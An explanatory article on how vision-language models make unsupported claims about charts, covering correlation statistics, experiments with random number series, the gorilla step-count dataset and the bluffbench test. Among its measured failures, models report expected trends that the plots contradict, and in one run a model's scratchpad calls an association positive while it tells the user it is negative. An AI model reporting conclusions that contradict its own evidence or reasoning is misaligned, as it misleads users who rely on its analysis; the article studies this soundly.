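# Unsupported statistical claims by language models reading plots

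## What makes a claim about a plot unsupported?

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are often used to read charts. Someone uploads a plot, or asks an assistant to draw one from a data file, and the model describes it. Sometimes the description includes an unsupported claim, meaning a correlation, trend or distribution that the plotted data do not show. A claim can be true of the world and still be unsupported, because the test is whether the points in this particular plot back it up.

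In an invented example, a plot shows 75 points with no visible pattern, because a computer drew both coordinates at random. The model answers that there is "a moderate positive correlation" and suggests a reason for it. The answer is wrong, even though it is fluent and uses the right vocabulary.

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) uses made-up data on the weekly study hours and exam scores of 75 students. The two variables have essentially no correlation overall, but students who study around 20 to 25 hours a week score far higher than everyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in September 2025, identified that cluster but added that more study time went with "slightly better scores on average". The data don't support that claim, though most people would expect it to be true of students.

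### From image to sentence

A model can describe a plot without calculating anything. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) explains the design that three widely used open models share. A vision encoder splits the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. An adapter converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses. The language model receives them either as extra tokens in the prompt (tokens are the small units, often pieces of words, that it uses for text) or through layers that use the image vectors while processing the words. It writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the image, the axis labels, the question and the earlier conversation.

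A model may write "positive correlation" because of where the dots lie, or because of a prior expectation, meaning what it would predict from the variable names, a famous dataset or the conversation before looking at the plot. The wording is the same either way. Some assistants can also run code to compute the correlation, but then the number comes from the data file, not the picture.

### The terms

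A scatter plot has one point per observation, with one variable on the horizontal axis and another on the vertical. A histogram divides the range of a single variable into intervals, with a bar showing the number of observations in each. A variable's distribution is how its values spread over that range, for instance in one central hump or in two separate ones.

Correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two variables follow a straight line:

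$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Points above both averages or below both raise r, while points above one and below the other lower it. When these contributions cancel, r is 0 and there is no linear relationship. For the ten students whose figures Couch and Altman print, r is about 0.11.

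Null data are generated or shuffled so that the variables are unrelated, and a null plot is a plot of null data.

Hallucination is the usual word for unsupported model output, but researchers define it differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation then extended it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a factually correct one. *HalluLens* (2025) separates intrinsic hallucination, which is inconsistent with the input, from extrinsic hallucination, which is inconsistent with the training data. Under that scheme, an unsupported claim about a plot is intrinsic because the plot is the input. *Losing the Plot* (2025) lists misread trends as one form of chart hallucination, alongside made-up values.

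A narrower idea fits the present subject better. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, define what they call unsupported relational inference as a difference:

$$\text{IPP} = E_M - E_{\text{evid}}$$

E_M is the strength of a relationship as the model perceives it, and E_evid is the strength that the evidence supports. If E_M is greater than E_evid, the model has gone beyond the evidence. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination because each statement can be accurate even when the connection between them is not. A model could read the coordinates of all 75 points correctly and still infer a trend that isn't there.

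Mai and colleagues tested the idea on written statements. Applying it to plots takes some care because both quantities in the subtraction are hard to determine. The model usually gives its quantity as an adjective, such as "moderate". When people described scatter plots for *Words of Estimative Correlation* (2019), they used words for the strength of a relationship evenly across the whole range of correlations. "Moderate" therefore has no agreed value, and anyone who grades such answers has to choose one beforehand.

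### Three different errors

The plainest error is to claim a relationship where the data show none. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, found a version of this error in a test without images. They gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 (April 2025 versions), short series of whole numbers and asked them to explain "the regularity" in each. Some of the series were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. For these, "This series is random" counted as a correct answer, but the models often stated a rule that the numbers did not fit. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to these errors, because "the regularity" implies that there is one.

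A model can also report the expected relationship between two variables instead of the one in the plot. Couch and Altman took mtcars, a table of car measurements well known to users of the statistics language R, and secretly replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus its own. This flipped the plot from left to right and reversed the sign of the correlation without changing its size, so fuel efficiency rose with "horsepower". Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a negative relationship. Their claim is unsupported because the plot shows the opposite, but checking it against outside facts would not reveal the error, since the relationship is negative for real cars.

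An inability to read plots is unlikely to explain the error. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave similar models plots with neutral names such as x and y, and the models described 85 to 100 percent of them correctly. The error has also become much rarer in newer models, according to *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, in which Couch and Altman (2026) report a June 2026 rerun of bluffbench, their test built from such altered data.

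The remaining error is to report routine statistics for a plot while missing its actual structure. In *Your AI can't see gorillas*, the blogger chi-raag (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of daily step counts and body mass index for 1,786 people. The table came from a study of how students explore data, and its points form a gorilla when drawn as a scatter plot. Both models produced averages and standard deviations. Claude added correlations of −0.31 for men and −0.23 for women, called the distributions roughly normal, and concluded that people who walk more tend to have a lower body mass index. Neither model mentioned anything odd about the plots it had just made. When chi-raag uploaded the scatter plot as an image, both said the pattern looked artificial, though neither recognised the gorilla. At least part of the failure, then, was that the models had not examined the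 plots they drew.

In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) found that GPT 4.1 used terms such as mean, range and variance about twice as often when it had only the raw numbers as when it had only the scatter plot. For Claude 3.5, the difference was up to tenfold. Even with the correct plot, the models sometimes described the data wrongly. On arch-shaped data with only three of twenty points beyond the peak, Claude mentioned a logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid curve in 91 percent of its answers when it had the right plot, against 25 percent with the numbers alone. Those curves are a wrong account of how the data arose, but three noisy points past a peak are thin evidence, and a careful person might hesitate too. Posit (2026), the company where Couch and Altman work, reports that current models catch conspicuous oddities in plots but still miss most subtle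 ones.

Null plots with neutral labels will expose invented relationships, but they cannot show whether a model would deny a real relationship that is unexpected. That requires a separate test, and neither test would catch a model that reports a correct coefficient for points that form a picture of an animal.

### When is there "no pattern"?

Calling a claim unsupported requires a standard for what unrelated data look like. Even two columns of random numbers almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. For example, a few high values of one variable may be paired by chance with high values of the other, making the points on a scatterplot slope upward.

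Statistics gives the size of that tilt. If two variables are unrelated and roughly normal (each with a single bell-shaped hump), then for n points the quantity

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

follows a known curve, Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Solving for r gives the range that holds 95 percent of unrelated samples. The limits below come from the table of critical values that Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues, in *Correlation Coefficients*, print for students of psychology.

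| Points in the plot | Range of r in 95% of unrelated samples |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| 50 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 75 | −0.23 to 0.23 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

If two variables are unrelated, the correlation r in a sample of n points will usually fall within about 2/√n of zero. For the ten printed students, that range is about ±0.63, so their r of 0.11 is well inside it. Even in the full set of 75, an r of 0.15 or 0.2 would give no good reason to think that studying and scores are related.

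A small non-zero r is therefore not evidence of a relationship, though it can still accurately describe the sample. "These points tilt very slightly upward" may be correct even when "more study goes with better scores" is unsupported, because the second sentence implies that the tilt is not just due to chance. Models and people both tend to write the second kind of sentence.

One in twenty samples of unrelated variables falls outside the range, so a researcher who generates 100 null plots should expect about five with a tilt that looks real, and should check each plot's actual r before marking an answer wrong. An r inside the range also does not prove that the variables are unrelated. If the true correlation is 0.3, a sample of 20 points will land outside the range only about a quarter of the time. A small plot is often not enough to tell whether two variables are related.

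When the variables are far from normal, shuffling directly gives the range of r expected by chance. One keeps the horizontal values in place, randomly reassigns the vertical values, computes r, and repeats this a few thousand times. The lineup protocol, which hides a real plot among shuffled ones to see whether anyone can pick it out, uses the same idea.

### What r leaves out

The correlation r measures only how closely points follow a straight line. The classic demonstration is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of eleven points each that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In all four, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.50, the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x, and r is 0.816, far higher than eleven unrelated points would normally give.

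The four plots look very different. The first shows points scattered around a rising line. The second is a smooth curve that climbs, levels off and turns down. The third is a straight line except for one outlier, which lowers r below 1. In the fourth, ten of the eleven points have the same x value and show no relationship, and one distant point produces the entire correlation. "A strong positive correlation" is arithmetically correct for all four plots but describes only the first one well.

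A plot can also show a clear pattern when the correlation is near zero. Min, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, cite Anscombe's quartet and a later collection, the Datasaurus dozen, as reasons to plot data before analysing them. The thirteen datasets in that collection each have 142 points and a correlation of about −0.06, well within the range for unrelated data, yet the points in one of them form a picture of a dinosaur.

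The gorilla plot is like the quartet in that the statistics may be correct but the plot undermines the conclusion drawn from them. With roughly 900 people in each group, chance alone would keep r within about 0.07 of zero, so Claude's −0.31 and −0.23 are easily statistically significant. But the plot gives reason to doubt that they reflect a real relationship between walking and weight. The study-hours plot has the opposite problem, since "no correlation" would be correct but would miss the jump, which is the one thing an analyst would want to investigate.

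### Asking and scoring

How often a model makes unsupported claims depends partly on the type of question. An open question lets the model describe the plot in its own words. A listed-answer question asks it to choose one answer from a list, such as "positive, negative or none". The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing without looking at the plot, which is 1/k when the guesses are spread evenly over k listed answers. Abstention means saying that the plot does not show enough to answer the question, or that the model cannot tell.

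How a study treats abstentions can change its results considerably. Mai and colleagues, for instance, excluded non-committal answers before their analysis, so their figures describe only definite answers.

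## Do models report relationships in data that have none?

The direct test is to give a model datasets that contain no relationships and measure its false-positive rate, the share of those datasets in which it reports a relationship. This rate means little without the share of real relationships the model finds, because a model that always answered "nothing there" would make no false claims but would be useless. The experiments closest to this design mostly use lists of numbers or written records instead of plots, and the wording of their questions strongly affects the results.

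### Rules and effects that aren't there

Ishikawa and colleagues mixed random number series with regular ones, so their test measures how models respond to both. Of the 724 series, 262 followed a simple rule, such as adding the same amount each time. Another 262 followed a rule except for one number that was off by 1. The remaining 200 were random, though half of these rose at every step. The researchers gave a model five numbers from a series and asked it to explain the regularity in one sentence.

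All five models explained every constant-step series correctly. On the 100 series that were random without restriction, only 27 percent of their answers were acceptable on average. An answer was acceptable if it called the series random or gave a rule that fitted all five numbers, and with so few numbers such a rule sometimes exists by chance. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid rule: the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, while the other two rise by 24. Most invented rules did not fit all five numbers. In a preliminary trial, GPT-4.1 described 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24, which works for the first two steps but then gives 40 instead of 25. Other answers, from o3 and the smaller o4-mini, used atomic numbers, tarot and telephone country codes.

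The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model it could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the results for the 100 unrestricted random series.

| Model (2024–25 versions) | Called it random, original prompt | Called it random, with permission | Acceptable answers, original prompt | Acceptable answers, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
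| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking | 17% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 86% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt, which allowed models to answer "random", removed most of the error for four of the five models, and their scores on the regular series stayed about the same or rose. These models could evidently tell many random series from regular ones, but seldom said so until the prompt allowed it. Some of the gain may come only from a greater readiness to answer "random", since the new sentence hints that some series are random. With that sentence in the prompt, o4-mini answered "random" for 59 percent of one group of almost-regular series, and the scoring counted this as a success even though four of the five numbers fitted a rule.

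The models also made the opposite mistake with almost-regular series. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered that each number is eight more than the one before, although the last step is seven. Even when allowed to answer "random", the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these series. Similarly, models may be more likely to report a relationship in a scatter plot with a slight accidental tilt than in one with no tilt.

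A weakness of the grading is that o3 graded every answer, including its own. It rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on the unrestricted random series, which Ishikawa and colleagues take as evidence that o3 stated rules it could recognise as wrong. But the grading prompt, unlike the original prompt, also described how the series was generated, so o3 had more information when grading than when answering.

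A medical version of the test comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They adapted a standard task from psychology, in which a person reads a series of patient records, each stating whether the patient took a medicine and whether the patient recovered, and then rates how well the medicine works. The quantity to judge is the contingency, the difference that the medicine makes to the chance of recovery:

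$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{medicine}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no medicine})$$

If 40 of 100 patients recover with the medicine and 40 of 100 recover without it, ΔP is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the records contain no evidence that the medicine has an effect. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios of this kind, each with 20 to 100 patients, and asked three models from 2024 to rate effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In an earlier version of the work, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) reported that a single run with GPT-4o mini never produced the correct answer of 0, while a run with Claude did so 12 percent of the time and a run with Gemini 28.5 percent.

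Knowledge of particular drugs doesn't explain the high ratings. Some scenarios paired a real treatment with a real complaint, such as paracetamol and fever, while others used invented names. The invented treatments scored, if anything, slightly higher.

The test format explains some of the above-zero ratings. Zero is the bottom of the scale, so any uncertainty or random variation in the answers can only raise the average. The model had to reply with only a number, which left no way to indicate that the records were inconclusive, and the prompt for the invented drugs opened by suggesting that the medicine could resolve the illness immediately. A model that misread the question and reported the recovery rate among treated patients would also give an answer well above zero. The most serious problem is that every scenario had zero contingency. Without scenarios in which the medicine worked, the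 test can't show whether GPT-4o mini inferred an effect from the records or would have answered "75" whatever they contained.

In the 2024 version, the models also wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, and the researchers counted the headlines that presented the correlation as a cause. When writing as a journalist, GPT-4o mini did this in 35 percent of cases, Gemini in 29 percent and Claude in 17.5 percent. An earlier study found the same error in 22 percent of press releases written by people. Because these abstracts did contain a correlation, this error differs from the near-universal failure on the rating scale, and it was far less common.

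### When the picture and the numbers disagree

Both of those tests used only text. Li and colleagues used images, testing GPT 4.1 (April 2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) on 1,200 artificial datasets, each presented in five ways, for a total of 12,000 trials. The model received the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank white image, the numbers with a plot of different data, the numbers with the correct plot, or the correct plot alone. The axes had no labels, so variable names could not suggest an answer. The prompt asked for patterns, trends and features of interest.

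The blank image condition tested whether attaching any picture would change the answers. The blank image did not improve them over the numbers alone, so the benefit of a correct plot came from its content. This condition cannot show whether a model describes patterns in an empty picture, because the model always received the real numbers too. A model that reported three clusters could have found them in the numbers.

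In one task with mismatched plots, the data formed two to five clusters, but the image showed a single round cloud. Both models tended to answer "two", however many clusters the data had. When the data had three or more, that answer matched neither the data nor the image. "Two" may be something of a default, since the models' errors were nearly always undercounts, and their accuracy without a correct plot fell sharply once there were more than two clusters.

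In 800 of these trials, the two models together mentioned only seven times that the picture and the numbers disagreed. Nobody had asked them to check, but an analyst who received a table with five clusters and a plot with one would be expected to point out the mismatch. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the counting, and the researchers verified about a tenth of its evaluations by hand. The count could be off by a few, but only a much larger error would change the conclusion.

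In a second task, the numbers followed an arch but the image showed a straight line. The models identified the arch less than half as often as under any other condition, and they used words such as "curved" and "nonlinear" up to eight times less often. These models did use the images, which clearly influenced them more than the numbers did here. A description can therefore match the plot but be wrong about the data the user supplied with it.

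### A gorilla among the step counts

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, created the gorilla dataset for an experiment on students. They invented step counts and body mass indexes and gave them to two groups. One group had three hypotheses to test, for example that steps and body mass index are negatively correlated in women, and could also report anything else they noticed. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Testing the hypotheses does not require a plot, and many students never made one.

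In the group with hypotheses, 14 of 19 students missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of 14 in the other group. Yanai and Lercher report an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034), but this is weak evidence from only 33 students. Bayesian Spectacles' reanalysis, *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, found the results about six times more probable if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they make no difference. Allowing for an effect in either direction reduced that ratio to three.

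In February 2025, chi-raag gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the open instructions, under which most students had found the gorilla. The prompt told the models to assume that both traits were normally distributed, examine the data appropriately, and say what they noticed.

ChatGPT drew three plots and calculated averages. Women averaged 8,014 steps a day and men 6,891, and some people had recorded no steps. It found no strong visible correlation in the scatter plot, added that more steps might go with a lower body mass index, and offered to run a correlation analysis. chi-raag then uploaded an image of the same scatter plot and asked ChatGPT to look again. It now said the plot had "unintentionally formed an artistic pattern" and offered, among other things, to redraw it with trend lines or with the points slightly displaced.

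Claude calculated the correlations straight away and wrote code for two histograms and a scatter plot. When chi-raag asked it to look closely at the scatter plot, it replied that body mass index ran from 15 to 32 and steps went no higher than 15,000, both of which can be found in the table. It suggested that these limits might have made the correlations look weaker than they were. Nothing in the exchange indicates that Claude had received an image of the plot by then.

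Claude's answer changed only after chi-raag uploaded ChatGPT's version of the plot. Claude then described horizontal bands, curves like parabolas and empty gaps between them, concluded that someone had probably generated the data artificially, and withdrew its earlier findings as likely artefacts. An analyst who reached that conclusion would know not to publish the correlation, even without identifying the animal in the plot.

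In its original statistics, Claude called both distributions roughly normal, but the prompt had told it to assume this, so it is weak evidence that Claude would invent a normal distribution unprompted. The code that chi-raag published also loads the file named for women as the men's data and the file named for men as the women's data. Claude's correlations for men and women are therefore probably swapped, an error that neither model could have detected.

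These models may be able to recognise the gorilla, even though neither named it. Both received the image in the middle of a long conversation about steps, body mass and correlation, which may have steered their answers. Either model might have named the animal if it had been shown the picture alone in a fresh conversation and asked a question such as "What is this?" chi-raag did not try that, and ran each conversation only once. Removing the axis labels and repeating the question many times would distinguish a failure to recognise the shape from a failure to mention it during a statistical analysis. A newer model would be harder to test, because the gorilla plot has been public since 2020 and the model could recognise it from training.

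chi-raag suggested that models err in the opposite direction from people, who see faces in clouds and trends in noise, and might therefore be a useful check on over-interpretation. The number series count against this. Those models saw a great deal of order in noise when the question asked for it. Missing a gorilla and inventing a rule are compatible failures, since a model can overlook the shape of the points and still report a trend across them.

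### False insights among people

People also make false claims when they read plots. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), participants explored artificial data with a charting tool and reported what they found. Over 60 percent of the reported insights were false.

*Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, a doctoral thesis (Zgraggen, 2018), gives the fuller account. The participants were 28 university students who had taken at least an introductory statistics course. Each had up to 15 minutes with a dataset of 300 or 1,000 records about either shoppers or sleepers, and wrote down any "reliable observations". A program had paired the variables, correlated the two in each pair, and left all other combinations unrelated. Because the researchers knew which relationships existed, they could mark every observation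 true or false.

The students produced 155 insights. On average, 37.5 percent of a student's insights were correct, and 74 percent of the positive ones, such as "age and purchase amount are correlated", were false. Students wrongly denied a real relationship only once in the study, going by the reported average of 0.036 per student.

The 74 percent figure is a false discovery rate, the share of positive claims that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, the share of cases with no relationship that are wrongly said to have one, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a person or model claims a relationship in 90 percent of plots that have one and in 10 percent of plots that have none. If only 10 of every 100 plots contain a real relationship, this produces nine true claims and nine false ones. The false discovery rate is then 50 percent, even though the false-positive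 rate is 10 percent.

The study's shopping data had 12 variables, which make 66 possible pairs, and only six of those pairs were related. A student who picked pairs at random and called each one correlated would have been wrong about 90 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because many of the insights were about averages, not correlations, but the scarcity of real relationships must account for part of the high error rate.

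Looking at many charts makes false discoveries more likely. Zgraggen illustrates this with a fictional charity worker who searches ten years of donor data for a link between thank-you gifts and repeat donations. The data are random, but 2016, when the gift was a USB stick, looks different, and a test of that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028. Correcting for all ten comparisons raises the p-value to 0.306, well above the usual 5 percent threshold. Ten independent tests of unrelated data at that threshold have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The same problem arises when an AI assistant draws dozens of charts from one file and reports the most striking one.

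According to *Odds and insights*, people's error rates probably also depend on their incentives and on whether the charts show uncertainty. Zgraggen's students faced no penalty for a false insight and were asked to find things, much like the models that had to explain "the regularity" in random numbers. The two results still can't be used to rank people against models, because the tasks, the scoring and the proportion of real patterns all differed.

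### Random scatter plots

None of these experiments measures how often a model claims a correlation across a large set of null plots. The number-series experiments have the closest design, but their rates do not apply to plots. A rule for five numbers is exact, so a single exception disproves it, whereas "a slight upward trend" across 75 random points may accurately describe that sample. A model also reads the numbers as text but has to extract the positions of dots from an image.

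*GRAB*, by Roberts, Han and Albanie, asked models to read correlation coefficients from plots, some with a true value near zero. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 21 percent of the benchmark's 3,284 questions correctly. That score also covers gradients, areas and many other properties, and it requires exact matches, so it can't serve as a false-positive rate. If the true correlation is 0.0, an answer of 0.1 is marked wrong just as 0.9 is. The researchers also chose questions partly to avoid too many answers close to zero, since a model could otherwise score well by guessing zero. This left fewer of the near-zero correlations that matter here.

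A direct measurement would mix null plots with plots of weak and strong relationships, give the null plots neutral axis labels, and ask an open question that does not presuppose a pattern. It would need many null plots to estimate the rate of false claims precisely. If a model claimed a relationship in 20 of 100 null plots, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 29 percent. If it made no false claims on 100 null plots, its true rate could still be one in 33.

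Histograms need a separate test, with shapes that plainly contradict the usual description, such as two humps or a flat top. The closest evidence here is Claude's "roughly normal" description in the gorilla conversation, but the prompt had supplied that answer.

All of these results are also limited by the age of the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025 in the number, medicine and mismatched-chart tests. Newer models do better on bluffbench and may well do better on null plots too, but bluffbench tests whether a model correctly describes an unexpected relationship, which is a different task from recognising that there is none.

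## What do models say when a plot contradicts their expectations?

Bluffbench, the main test of how models handle unexpected relationships, grew out of a search for a software fault. Couch and Altman (2026) write in *Agents for correct, transparent, and reproducible data analysis* that they were building a data-analysis assistant and wanted to check that images of its plots were reaching the model. They reversed the horsepower column in mtcars and asked for a plot of horsepower against fuel efficiency. The model described the familiar downward slope, as it presumably would have if it had received no image.

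They concluded that the images were not reaching the model and kept changing the code that sent them, without success. Then they had the model run a few lines of code that drew between three and ten points in a random colour, so that neither the number nor the colour could be predicted from the code. The model correctly reported three cyan points, which showed that the images had been arriving all along.

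### How bluffbench works

The test has three groups of plots. For the first, Couch and Altman made 11 items by secretly changing well-known datasets, including mtcars, diamonds (diamond prices) and iris (flower measurements). The second group has 13 items of invented data whose names suggest a relationship that the data do not have. One is the study-hours table, and another lists Douglas firs whose height and circumference trace a parabola instead of rising together. The third group uses neutral names such as df, x and y, and shows how well a model reads plots without hints about the answer.

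In each run, hidden code first alters or creates the data. The model then gets a short request, such as "plot mpg vs hp in mtcars and tell me what you see". It writes the plotting code, receives the picture and describes it. The model has therefore already used the names of the dataset and its variables before it receives the picture.

According to the *bluffbench* documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each answer by comparing it with a written account of what an accurate description of that item should contain. This works well when the question is whether a line slopes up or down. It works less well when an answer is half right, such as one that correctly describes an odd cluster but also wrongly reports a trend, because the only possible grades are correct and incorrect.

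Each item ran three times per model, giving 33 runs on the altered datasets and 39 on the invented ones. Repeated runs on the same plot are likely to agree, so the scores carry less information than they would from that many independent runs.

The first models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Couch and Altman later reported that all three scored in the single digits on the altered datasets, 50 to 65 percent on the invented data and 67 to 85 percent on the neutral plots. Poor chart reading cannot explain such a large drop on the altered datasets. The gap between the invented data and the neutral plots is harder to interpret, because the invented data include shapes, such as a sudden jump, that may be hard to describe under any labels. Plotting the same points twice, once with suggestive names and once with neutral ones, would separate the effect of the labels from that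 of the shapes.

### The reversed horsepower plot

In the real mtcars table, the correlation between horsepower and miles per gallon is about −0.78, so in the altered table it is about +0.78. The change also gives some cars strange values. The Maserati Bora, which has the most horsepower in the real table at 335, now has 0 and appears at the left edge of the plot, at 15 miles per gallon. The Honda Civic goes from 52 horsepower to 283 and appears at the far right, at 30 miles per gallon.

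All three models nevertheless described the usual negative relationship, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 called "strong" and GPT-5 called "clear". None of the published excerpts mentions a car with zero horsepower.

The diamonds item also reverses the expected relationship, with larger diamonds costing less than smaller ones. When Altman and Couch tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for their January 2026 article, none of them ever reported the reversal. Opus 4.5 described "a strong positive relationship between carat (diamond size) and price".

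In the models' defense, an analyst would also be right to distrust the mtcars data if a plot of it sloped the wrong way. The dataset appears in countless tutorials, so a corrupted file is a far more likely explanation than a real change in the relationship. But the user asked for a description of the plot, and a model that distrusts the data should point out the conflict. These answers instead presented the expected slope as something observed, which left the user with no reason to check. Altman and Couch add that a model is more likely to describe the diamonds plot correctly if the user mentions having modified the data, and that real users seldom try to trick an assistant.

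The wording of an answer does not indicate whether it is right. In their talk, Couch and Altman showed three descriptions of the Douglas fir plot, all from the same model. The descriptions were similar in length, tone and vocabulary, but only one identified the parabola.

### What is the correlation in the study-hours data?

The study-hours plot is less clear-cut. Couch and Altman write that it shows "essentially no correlation" apart from its jump, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's remark that more study went with "slightly better scores on average" looks like a plain error. Readers can check this with the code in Posit's *bluffbench* repository.

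The code draws weekly study hours for 75 students evenly from the range 2 to 35. Every student starts from a score of 62. Those who study between 20 and 25 hours get 28 extra points, and everyone's score then receives random noise with a standard deviation of 4. (The code also keeps scores between 40 and 100, which changes almost nothing.)

The expected correlation is the covariance of hours and scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The noise has nothing to do with study hours, so only the 28-point bonus contributes to the covariance. The favoured band is 5 hours wide out of 33, so it holds 5/33 of the students, or about 11 of the 75. Its midpoint is 22.5 hours, while the average over all students is 18.5. Therefore

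$$\text{Cov} = 28 \times \frac{5}{33} \times (22.5 - 18.5) \approx 16.97$$

For hours spread evenly over a range of 33, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\text{hours}} = \frac{33}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 9.53$$

The scores vary partly because some students get the bonus and others don't, and partly because of the noise:

$$\sigma_{\text{scores}} = \sqrt{28^2 \times \frac{5}{33} \times \frac{28}{33} + 4^2} \approx 10.81$$

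Dividing gives

$$r \approx \frac{16.97}{9.53 \times 10.81} \approx 0.16$$

Some arithmetic supports Claude's sentence. The best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.19 points for each extra hour, or about 6 points across the whole range. Students above 18.5 hours are expected to average 70.5, compared with 62 for those below.

It is still a poor description. Outside the band, the expected score is 62 whether a student works 5 hours or 33. Going from 15 hours to 22 raises it by 28 points, and going from 22 to 30 lowers it by the same amount. The slight upward tilt exists only because the band lies to the right of the centre. With a jump of the same size, the expected correlation would be exactly zero if the band ran from 16 to 21 hours, and −0.16 if it ran from 12 to 17. A straight line accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in scores, while knowing who falls inside the band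 accounts for about 86 percent.

"Essentially no correlation" is also loose, but it is easier to defend. With 75 points, an r of 0.16 is well within the range expected by chance, although the variables are plainly related.

The other two models did somewhat better. GPT-5 listed the band as a distinct cluster under "possible subgroups/outliers", although 11 of 75 students is a large share to call outliers. Gemini 2.5 Pro observed that the 20-to-25-hour group did better than students who worked even longer and suggested that other factors might be involved, which is close to what an analyst would want. In all three excerpts the model had noticed the jump, so this item mostly tests how a model interprets an odd feature once it has found one.

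### Attempts to correct the answers

When Couch and Altman first published the test in November 2025, they reported that telling the model to look at the plot and set aside what it already knew had made little difference. By January they had tried four more elaborate methods.

The first was a memo that the model had to write itself before answering, describing only the visual elements of the plot, as though it knew nothing about the subject and could not read the axis labels. It could then use any knowledge it had to interpret the plot. The memo raised accuracy to 92 percent on the invented data but had no effect on the altered datasets. Combining it with extended thinking, which let Claude Opus 4.5 use up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning before it replied, also brought some improvement on the invented data and none on the altered datasets.

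A model can tell the user something that contradicts its own scratchpad. Couch described a run in which the model wrote in its scratchpad that the association was positive and that this was weird, then told the user the association was negative.

The third method used a second copy of the same model, which had no access to the conversation. It received only the picture and an instruction to ignore the labels, and it described the plots fairly accurately. The main model then received this description instead of the image, but still tended to report the relationship it would have predicted. In one diamonds run, the second copy correctly described a falling relationship and the main model reported a rising one. A misread image cannot explain that answer, because the main model was working from the text description.

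Finally, Altman and Couch used prefilling, which lets a developer write the opening of the model's reply. They began the reply with the second copy's description, which was accurate. Scores went up, but mostly because the grading model gave credit for the inserted text. The main model often went on to contradict that text.

None of this raised Opus 4.5 above roughly 10 percent on the altered datasets. Altman and Couch don't explain why the memo worked for one group and failed for the other. A reasonable guess is that a pair of variable names creates a much weaker expectation than a dataset that recurs throughout the training material.

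Altman and Couch reject using the second copy's description as the final answer, even though it was usually right, because an analyst needs the context. Analysts use labels and background knowledge to determine what the units are, which values are impossible and whether a result is surprising enough to investigate. An assistant that ignored this context would describe the reversed horsepower plot correctly but would not notice that anything was wrong with the car data.

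### Scores up to June 2026

Newer models improved the results, which the prompts had not done. The table lists each model that set a record on the altered datasets. Each run count is the whole number out of 33 that fits the published percentage.

| Model | Release | Correct on altered datasets | Runs out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% | 4 |
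| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% | 24 |

A rise from 3 correct runs to 24 is far too large to be luck, even with only 11 different plots. The top two models are two runs apart, so their order means little. Model size alone doesn't explain the gains, because Gemma 4 briefly held the record, and Couch and Altman describe its family as small enough to run on a high-end laptop.

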